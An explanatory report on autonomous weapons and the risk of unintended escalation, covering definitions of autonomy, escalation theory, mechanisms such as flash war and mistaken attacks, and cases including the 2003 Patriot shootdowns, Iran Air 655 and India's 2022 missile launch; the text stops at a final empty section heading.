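# Autonomous weapons and unintended escalation: transparency, command and defence AI rules

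## What are autonomous weapons, escalation and the chain of command?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most writers call Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition covers more than the phrase "killer robots" suggests, including guns that have defended warships since the 1980s and some of the cheap drones that Russia now sends into Ukraine.

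People object to autonomous weapons for several reasons, including the danger to civilians and the difficulty of assigning blame when one goes wrong. They also fear that a weapon acting on its own software might start or widen a conflict without any government choosing to do so. Judging this risk requires knowing how much the operators leave to the weapon, how the other side interprets its actions, and through whom a government controls it.

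### Degrees of autonomy

The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Once a person has picked the target, nearly everything else can be automatic, so a semi-autonomous missile may track the target, time its own shot and steer itself in. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a drone ordered to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

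Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, shows that autonomy in weapons can be decades old and limited to a narrow task. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) dates its first installation to 1980, aboard the carrier Coral Sea. By itself, Phalanx searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. It guards one ship at short range against threats that have already got past the fleet's other defences. Crews can control the newer version more closely, from stations where they can see and identify a target before the gun fires, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX.

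NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian homing drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. With drones of this sort, an operator usually finds and marks a target, and the software then stays locked on to it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Nobody can steer the drone in its final seconds, yet it is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person chose what it would hit.

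On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front line, with no radio link back. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to hit that target and flew into a block of flats instead, where the blast killed three people who had taken cover.

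Experts disagree on what to call this. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the deaths as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Amy McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 article, says the same drone had "partial autonomy" because people had picked the general area. They do not dispute the facts. The drone was autonomous by the American definition, since propane tanks in general are a class of target, but it is fair to say that its operators had narrowed its choices a good deal.

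This is why Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on such policy at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous. That depends on both the machine and the people using it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. That procedure makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon even though its hardware would allow it to be an autonomous one, so an outsider could not tell which it was by looking at the drone.

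### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

Talk of AI "deciding to strike" can refer to separate decisions. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish the decision to begin a military operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Autonomous weapons are used for the third. For the second, militaries use decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets or courses of action to people but does not itself fire. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used one such system, Maven, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. People decide whether to accept a system's recommendation, then pass the target to whoever operates the weapons. Those weapons may have much autonomy or none.

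The software in these weapons also differs from the large general models that worry AI researchers, which are better suited to planning and analysis. Investigators found that two of the Zaporizhzhia drones ran image recognition on a consumer minicomputer that sells from $249. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that the drone's AI is very different from the kind that runs in data centres and powers chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reported in 2026 that there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any large general model in an autonomous weapon.

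Where an error occurs affects the risk of escalation. A faulty weapon hits one or a few wrong targets, whereas a faulty target list can send dozens of working weapons at the wrong targets, even if a person fires each one. A ban on autonomous weapons would not reduce the danger from faulty target lists.

### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), written for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, remains a standard account of escalation. It defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Thresholds depend on perception, so one side may see an escalation where the other does not. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not faced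 cruise missiles before in that war and saw their use as a major escalation.

Morgan and colleagues separate three ways in which escalation comes about. Deliberate escalation is the familiar one: a state knows it is crossing a line and does so for advantage. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy. (It brought the United States into the war far sooner than Berlin had expected. Deliberate acts can go wrong as well.)

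In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove north into North Korea. Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to give a warning, but it was too subtle, and Beijing did not realise that it had failed. Chinese troops entered the war, which continued for more than two years.

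Accidental escalation starts with a malfunction, mistake or unauthorised act that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

The idea of inadvertent escalation owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a conventional war between the superpowers could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. His argument was roughly that NATO, in a European war, would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet submarines in the Arctic, as any competent military would. But the radars were also part of the Soviet warning system, and some of the submarines carried the missiles Moscow would use to retaliate against a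 nuclear attack. Soviet leaders who saw both being destroyed might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and use their own nuclear weapons while they still could. This could happen without any malfunction or disobeyed order. Ten years later, in *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) treated such pressure as a natural part of conventional war between nuclear-armed states.

Unintended escalation includes both inadvertent and accidental escalation, which need different remedies. Threats do not deter a state from inadvertent escalation, because it does not know it is escalating. It needs to learn where the other side's thresholds lie. Accidents mostly begin at the front line, where RAND recommends reliable equipment, clear rules on when to fire, training, and effective command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which commanders direct forces).

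An essay from the MIT Center for International Studies accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authority. The cases above fit that view, since fighting was already under way in both 1940 and 1950. In 1940, stray bombs led to the destruction of British cities only because leaders on both sides chose to respond. A single machine is probably much less likely to start a war from nothing than to make an existing crisis or war worse.

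### The chain of command, and the loop

A chain of command is the line of authority and responsibility that runs from political leaders through commanders to the people who operate weapons. Orders and limits pass down the chain, and reports pass back up. The chain can fail even when people operate every weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, American units followed standard procedures that the national leadership did not know about, which opened several paths to accidental escalation.

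Much of the debate concerns a narrower question, the human's place in the "loop". A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the first arrangement to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to "operator-supervised" weapons, which the directive counts as a kind of autonomous weapon. If nobody supervises the weapon, the human is "out of the loop". Supervision works only if the person has time to intervene. Phalanx can detect a threat and fire faster than any human could, so its crew may not be able to stop it in time.

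The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a human in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many states and campaigners want the stricter standard of "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on a definition.

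So an out-of-the-loop weapon can still be under the chain of command, provided that a commander with the authority to do so has limited where, when and against what it may act, and that it keeps to those limits. The hard cases arise when the battlefield changes after the commander has released the weapon. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is not settled whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original target is still responsible if they hit something unlawful.

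### Three meanings of transparency

Transparency is a common prescription for these problems, and people use the word for at least three different things.

Transparency can mean explanation to the operator, with the weapon's display showing what it is tracking, the software's confidence level, and what it will do next. It can also mean keeping records that let commanders and investigators reconstruct what a system did and why. The directive covers both by calling for technology that is transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". Records can also end up with the wrong people. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia carried an unencrypted computer, so Ukrainian specialists were able to read the terrain images and the code that specified what to attack.

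Disclosure to other states is separate from transparency to the operator, because even a display that works perfectly for its operator gives a rival no information. A government might tell a rival what its weapons can do, what limits it has placed on them, or which acts it would regard as escalation. This kind of transparency bears most directly on inadvertent escalation, and states have good reason to avoid it. An American academic could point out that a conventional war might leave the Soviet Union open to a nuclear first strike, but Morgan and colleagues remark that it would have been unthinkable for Soviet leaders to say so.

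### What is in use in 2026

Drones now cause most of the deaths in the war in Ukraine. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, attributes the figure in the title to Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister. Most of these drones are not autonomous in any strong sense. There are no reliable numbers, but McAuliffe takes reports to suggest that drones that use AI to recognise targets or guide themselves are a small percentage of the millions the two sides have flown. A person still chooses the target for most of these AI-equipped drones.

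That share is probably growing. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It added that a human decides whether to use the technology, which is a weaker assurance than saying a human chooses each target.

The clearest exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in early 2025 and can select and attack targets after launch. Versions from late that year had no external communications equipment, so no operator could have controlled them. Fedorov has said that Ukraine also used a drone in Crimea that chose its own targets without a link to a pilot, but nobody mass-produces it yet. In a middle case, an operator guides a drone to an area before it begins searching by itself. An expert who described this case in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN,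 doubted that operators would disappear soon, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians.

The United States has had Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system in service since the 1980s, but officials have not publicly confirmed whether it has, or is developing, lethal autonomous weapons that operate without supervision. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

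## How could an autonomous weapon cause escalation that nobody intended?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists unintended escalation among the security risks of military AI. Evidence for this risk is limited so far. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that researchers cannot yet measure how AI affects strategic stability, by which he means a balance in which countries start or escalate wars only deliberately.

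Theorists have proposed chains of events that could lead from a weapon's behaviour to a government's reaction. Each chain depends on every one of its steps, so most of the disagreement is about particular steps.

### A mistaken attack that looks deliberate

In the simplest case, an autonomous weapon attacks something its operators did not mean it to attack. The victim's government cannot tell whether the attack was deliberate, decides that assuming an accident would be too dangerous, and retaliates. The first government knows it did not order the original attack, so it sees the retaliation as unprovoked and strikes back. The first attack is accidental escalation, and the later ones are inadvertent escalation because each side thinks it is only responding.

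In his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre points out that an autonomous weapon could start an unintended escalation without misidentifying anything. A drone patrolling during a crisis might correctly recognise an enemy radar of the type it is meant to destroy, and destroy it when its commanders did not want any shooting.

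The harm a fault does depends on how long the weapon can act before someone corrects it. Scharre compares radar-hunting weapons, supposing that they all have the same faulty targeting software. HARM, a semi-autonomous American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the operator has picked, so the fault matters only if a wrong target is in its narrow field of view. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous and searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles (hypothetical when Scharre wrote) could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

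Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a reusable drone can patrol before any fighting has begun. A commander who sends an armed autonomous drone on such a patrol may be letting it decide whether to start hostilities.

Testing reduces these faults but does not remove them. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines, would contain at least 2,000 errors. He also describes an experiment in which image-recognition neural networks identified patterns resembling static as animals, with more than 99.6% confidence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that performance can drop sharply in unfamiliar surroundings. A weapon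 tested only in temperate Europe may work less well in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes.

What happens next depends on how the victim interprets the attack. Altmann and Sauer (2017) observe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomy is essentially a matter of software, so the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. The owner can say that the weapon malfunctioned, but a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that people are more likely to mistake errors for hostile acts when tension is already high. That is plausible, but a government that does not want a war also has good reason to accept the owner's explanation, even if it only half believes it.

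### A worked example

Suppose two hostile forces operate near each other for some months, and an autonomous weapon has to decide 5,000 times whether something is a target. Suppose also that each decision carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance of no wrongful attack is then 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one.

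Most mistakes need not lead to a reprisal. If the victim answers one error in ten with force, the chance of an error followed by a reprisal is 1 in 100,000 per encounter, and the chance of at least one reprisal over the period's 5,000 encounters is about 5%. Soldiers also shoot at the wrong things, so whether 5% is a lot depends on how they would have done in the same encounters.

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent of one another. That is a tolerable assumption for people, whose mistakes vary. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. Identical copies of a program can. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a flaw that testing had missed shut down all of their onboard computer systems.

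Now suppose that all the weapons share a flaw that matters only in certain conditions, such as an unusual haze or a new kind of decoy. These conditions arise in one crisis out of 100, and when they do, one encounter in 100 ends in a wrongful attack. Averaged over many crises, the error rate is still 1 in 10,000, but all the errors occur in one crisis out of 100, with about 50 wrongful attacks in that crisis.

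The chance of at least one mistake in any given crisis has therefore fallen from 39% to about 1%. But in the bad crisis, if each of the 50 attacks has a one in ten chance of provoking a reprisal, at least one reprisal is almost certain. The chance per attack would probably rise above one in ten as the attacks continued, since few governments would believe that 50 attacks were accidental. A military whose tests had never included the bad conditions would also have a spotless safety record, and might trust the weapon more as a result.

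### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also create the bad conditions on purpose. Scharre distinguishes between hacking (breaking into the system), spoofing (feeding it false data) and "behavioral hacking" (exploiting its predictable behavior). Someone who knows which shapes or signals a weapon treats as a target can reproduce them where an attack will do harm. The weapon might then attack a neutral ship, or a site that its owner had been careful not to attack, and the victim would blame the owner.

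Such knowledge may not be hard to get. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, for example, were unencrypted. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that adversaries will exploit reliance on autonomy through poisoned training data, misleading inputs and electronic warfare.

Most deception in war is meant only to make the enemy's weapons miss. Those who would use it to cause escalation are mainly third parties that want two rivals to fight each other, or weak belligerents trying to draw in an ally. The deceiver would have to steer the weapon onto a particular wrong target, which is harder than making it fail, and leave no traces. This chain of events therefore needs more skill and luck than the others. It matters because a clever opponent looks for the cases that trials left out, which makes any error rate measured in those trials less reliable.

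### Flash war

On 6 May 2010, prices on the New York Stock Exchange collapsed in the "flash crash". High-speed computer trading played an essential part, and the slide ended after "circuit breakers", rules that automatically halt trading, took effect. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which military systems interact so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can control it.

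Interacting programs can cause unintended escalation even when each one works as its designers intended. Altmann and Sauer give a less dangerous example from 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers kept reacting to each other until they had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed, before anyone had bought the book.

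Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots. They describe a severe crisis in which two states deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of attack within a split second or risk destruction, so its software may dodge or fire back without human approval. Sunlight glinting off metal then looks like a rocket flame, or a swarm's sudden turn looks like an attack. One side fires, the other side's software detects a real attack, and the exchange grows. The two states could not have tested the encounter beforehand, because neither has the other's software.

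A human on the loop may be too slow to prevent unintended escalation, because they must notice that something is wrong, understand it and get a command through. Scharre compares them to an inattentive passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". ARI likewise says that short decision times and the tendency to trust machines lead supervisors to approve a weapon's decisions without scrutiny.

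Competition could shorten the time further. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber warfare. He added that the country might have to reconsider if a rival proved more willing to delegate, a statement that gives rivals a reason to delegate first.

The comparison with the stock market understates the danger in one respect. A stock exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it and can stop them all at once, but no authority can do this to two hostile states. Scharre made this point in Foreign Policy (2018), as did Altmann and Sauer. An exchange can also cancel bad trades afterwards.

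In other respects, the comparison with automated trading overstates the danger. A computer can place another order almost instantly and at almost no cost, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and run out of fuel and ammunition. Two swarms might destroy each other within minutes. People would then have to order the next wave or an attack on the enemy's bases, unless a government had automated those decisions as well. The chain of escalation also requires autonomous weapons on both sides, as Altmann and Sauer accept.

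A flash battle is therefore easier to imagine than a flash war, but it could still be very dangerous. Leaders would have to decide what to do next after fresh losses and with little idea of who fired first. They might also feel that they had little time, and Horowitz warns that speed makes people rely on snap judgement instead of careful thought.

### Lost signals of restraint

States close to war often signal to each other through what their forces do. A patrol fires into the air, or a ship follows another without closing in, and the other side is meant to understand both the threat and its limit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border guarded by an AI weapon that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The side that fired the warning shots, now met with lethal force, may well conclude that the other government has rejected restraint, even though nobody in that government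 knew there had been a signal.

Autonomous weapons can also breach limits that develop during a conflict. The Forge's paper draws on two Cold War theorists, Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, who held that adversaries avoid escalation by respecting unspoken boundaries that both sides can recognise. For instance, two air forces might stop crossing a certain river without agreeing to. Pilots and their commanders can notice the pattern and follow it, but an autonomous weapon follows only the limits in its instructions. If its commander released it before the pattern formed and cannot recall it, it will cross the river.

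Autonomous weapons also make restraint harder to interpret. When a human crew holds fire, the other side can reasonably infer that somebody chose to, whereas a machine may have been following a cautious rule or may not have detected anything.

This mechanism depends on a military choosing to let the weapon fire on ambiguous evidence and choosing not to keep a person nearby who could interpret that evidence instead. People are not especially good at this either, as Washington's misreading of Beijing in 1950 showed, but autonomy removes the chance that someone on the spot will understand a signal that nobody had planned for.

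### A lower threshold for using force

Autonomous weapons can also affect leaders' decisions before any weapon goes wrong. When a mission puts no crew at risk of death or capture, a government may approve an operation it would otherwise have refused. Altmann and Sauer expect this effect to be strongest in democracies. The Forge's paper calls it a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they do not personally bear the consequences. More missions lead to more encounters with the other side, and so more chances for a mistake or a misreading.

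An opponent may also feel freer to harass or shoot down an uncrewed aircraft than one with a pilot in it. According to The Forge, Iran probably reasoned this way when it shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and then called it off.

That drone had no crew but was not an autonomous weapon, and a remotely piloted drone lowers the threshold just as much. But autonomy allows more drones to fly at once, because they don't each need a pilot and a radio link, so the supply of pilots no longer limits their number.

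The total danger may not go up. In the worked example, suppose that sending machines doubles the encounters to 10,000 but halves the chance that a victim responds to an error with force, because more of the things hit are unmanned. The two changes cancel out, and the chance of a reprisal stays at about 5%. Whether a lower threshold leads to more escalation depends on which change is larger, and that cannot be determined from theory alone.

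### Pressure to strike first

A first strike is deliberate escalation, but it belongs here because fear can drive a government to strike first even if it did not want war when the crisis began. This can happen when each side believes that attacking first brings a large advantage and knows that the other believes the same. Both then start to see waiting as riskier than attacking.

Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms will feed such fears. Swarms could be cheap and expendable, they would put no soldiers at risk, and they could come from many directions at once and overwhelm a defence. None of this is new by itself, they concede, but together it gives a strong incentive to go first. Small drones carry little explosive, yet they could still kill leaders or disable antennas and sensors. (The threat to nuclear forces raises the stakes further and is a subject of its own.)

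Horowitz took up the question in *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the abstract of a talk, he concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over choices in battle. His answer on first strikes is more cautious than Altmann and Sauer's. Grauer (2020) reports in *Article Review 137* that Horowitz grants that speed could reward whoever shoots first, but thinks leaders could hold back because they do not know how reliably their own weapons will perform or how the other side has programmed its weapons to respond. At a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a quicker defeat.

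Grauer also reviews work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, from the same journal issue, that uses mathematical models to study what happens when both sides keep investing in a technology. They found that growing investment in cyber weapons, and possibly in drone swarms, helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If that holds for swarms, the pressure to strike first would be greatest while both arsenals were still small.

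In another of the articles, Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the danger comes from military networks. A force that depends on a few central information systems is a tempting target, and its commanders know it, so both sides have a reason to act early. More dispersed networks make a crisis calmer. Autonomous weapons that can fight without a central link might therefore ease this pressure, but without that link they are also harder to call back.

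### Why autonomy might make escalation less likely

Several of these arguments can also be used to suggest that autonomous weapons might reduce escalation, since machines feel neither fear nor anger. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban, report supporters' argument that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and so could wait before returning fire. A 19-year-old at a checkpoint may shoot for fear of being killed. A commander could order a robot in the same position to hold fire until it was hit, accepting that some robots would be lost. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or badly trained people make lethal mistakes all the time, and that algorithms might reduce these mistakes.

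An autonomous weapon feels no fear, but it also has no misgivings. Altmann and Sauer point to Cold War false alarms of nuclear attack, in which people doubted the warnings and checked again. The absence of emotion therefore does not favour either side of the argument. Much depends on the rule the military gives the weapon for when to fire. A rule to wait would calm a crisis, but it lets the enemy shoot first, and commanders who expect a fast battle will be reluctant to accept that.

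A second reply is that leaders can accept the loss of a machine without having to avenge it. Destroying a drone can also let a government show resolve or vent anger without killing anyone. Erik Lin-Greenberg's war games, which The Forge's paper cites, found that players retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. This is a good answer to the fear that shooting down drones will lead to war, but a much weaker answer to the fear of a mistaken attack, because if an autonomous weapon kills a ship's crew, their government will hardly care that the attacker had no pilot.

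The third reply concerns what states are likely to build. Horowitz argues that many of the frightening scenarios assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, so they don't want ones that attack the wrong things. Leaders want to control escalation and keep their freedom to decide. In the United States, he says, the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to adopting it in critical systems. Horowitz makes this argument mainly about nuclear weapons, where mistakes would do the most harm and caution is greatest.

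The argument is weaker for cheap conventional drones. Russia uses the V2U, a drone that its operators cannot recall, presumably because jamming made drones that rely on an operator link a worse option. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so one more mistaken strike was unlikely to change its course. A government might be far more careful with the same weapon in a tense peace. Autonomous weapons may well spread first in wars that they can do little to escalate, and experience from those wars would provide little evidence of how they behave in a crisis.

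Horowitz suggests that AI could also give leaders more time to consider a response, by recognising a missile launch sooner. He doubts that technology is the main driver of escalation, because psychology and the habits of organisations do more to determine how people use it. Caitlin Talmadge, in an article that Grauer also reviews, similarly found that new weapons in the Cold War seldom created pressure to escalate on their own, though they could speed up pressures that came from political and military choices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, likewise predicts that AI will reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons more than it will transform strategy by itself.

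Horowitz thinks the alarming view and the reassuring one may each be right at different times. People tend to overestimate a new technology and stop looking for its errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little, and their confidence comes to match its performance only gradually. If he is right, the danger is greatest while commanders trust a weapon too much, and a good record in easy conditions could prolong that period.

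## What have real accidents and clashes shown?

In theories of unintended escalation, a machine makes a mistake and a government responds to it. A single real incident seldom provides evidence about both steps. In most cases where investigators have established what a machine did, the victims were allies with no reason to retaliate. Most cases where a rival government had to decide how to respond involved little or no autonomy.

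### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and uses software to classify them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

On 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The jet's transponder, a device that answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed, and the Patriot system misidentified it, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). US Central Command's investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures. On 2 April, a Patriot battery destroyed an American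 F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. One of the aircraft had shown up as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars, so a crew had few ways to check what its own screen showed.

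The board's remaining criticism was that Patriot suited a war with heavier missile attacks. It ran largely automatically, and the military had trained its operators to trust the software, which makes sense in such a war. But in 30 days in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the number was two million, two shootdowns amount to an error rate of one in a million, which would look excellent in a trial. But the board's figures also show that two of the eleven targets Patriot fired at were friendly aircraft, while the other nine were enemy missiles. The problem would be worse for an autonomous weapon patrolling in a crisis before any fighting, because almost everything it met would be something it should not attack.

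The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. These changes would help only if operators had information besides the software's classification. A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado, but they had only a minute to decide and the software had misclassified the aircraft.

In the same war, an American pilot made the same kind of mistake without such software, firing on a Patriot battery after apparently mistaking it for an enemy missile site. None of these incidents widened the war, because everyone involved was on the same side.

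### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down a Dubai-bound Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had misread correct data from the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with computer displays.

Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes the next seven minutes. A crew member picked up a transponder signal that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The crew member had pointed the equipment at the airfield and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner, so the signal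 may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, another crew member reported that it was losing altitude, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. About 20 to 30 seconds later, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

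Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But he also recommended that the main display show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so he evidently thought the design could have helped the crew more. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

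The investigation was the US military's account of its own mistake. Crowe doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, and he held Iran mainly responsible, though he acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The technical findings are more reliable than the judgements about blame because those findings counted against the ship's own crew.

Iranian leaders called the attack deliberate. In the theory, retaliation should follow at this point, yet Iran did not widen the war. About two weeks later it accepted a United Nations ceasefire with Iraq, after nearly eight years of fighting. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side. If these historians are right, Iran mistook an accident for escalation and backed down because it was exhausted. A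 stronger or more confident government might have responded differently.

An Aegis accident 36 years after the Vincennes one also suggests that human control does not reliably prevent mistakes, even with newer technology. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. A Navy investigation blamed a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*.

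### Two crises that ended quietly

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike after learning that it would kill about 150 people. He considered that disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also suggested that someone on the Iranian side might have made a mistake.

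An Iranian commander said afterwards that Iran had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft flying close to the drone. Both governments therefore seem to have treated shooting down an uncrewed aircraft as less serious than shooting down a crewed one. The drone was unarmed and under human control, and the US president had time to change his mind, so the incident cannot show how a government would react to a mistake a drone made on its own.

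India's accidental missile launch in 2022 is closer to the case theorists fear, in which a weapon does something no government wanted. On 9 March an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. On 11 March India admitted that it had fired the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry and complained that India had not told it immediately, but it did not retaliate.

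In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers after an internal inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. India had blamed a malfunction within two days of the accident, so its first explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. A government may not know what happened that soon, which is a problem if its rival has only minutes to decide whether to believe its explanation.

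The two nuclear-armed rivals nevertheless got through the unannounced missile flight without Pakistan firing back. Luck played a large part, because there was only one missile, it hit nothing important, and the two countries were not in a crisis. If it had killed people during a border clash, Pakistan would have had much less reason to wait for an explanation. The missile also did not select its own target, so the accident is evidence about how states treat a claim of error, not about autonomy.

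### Jamming in Ukraine

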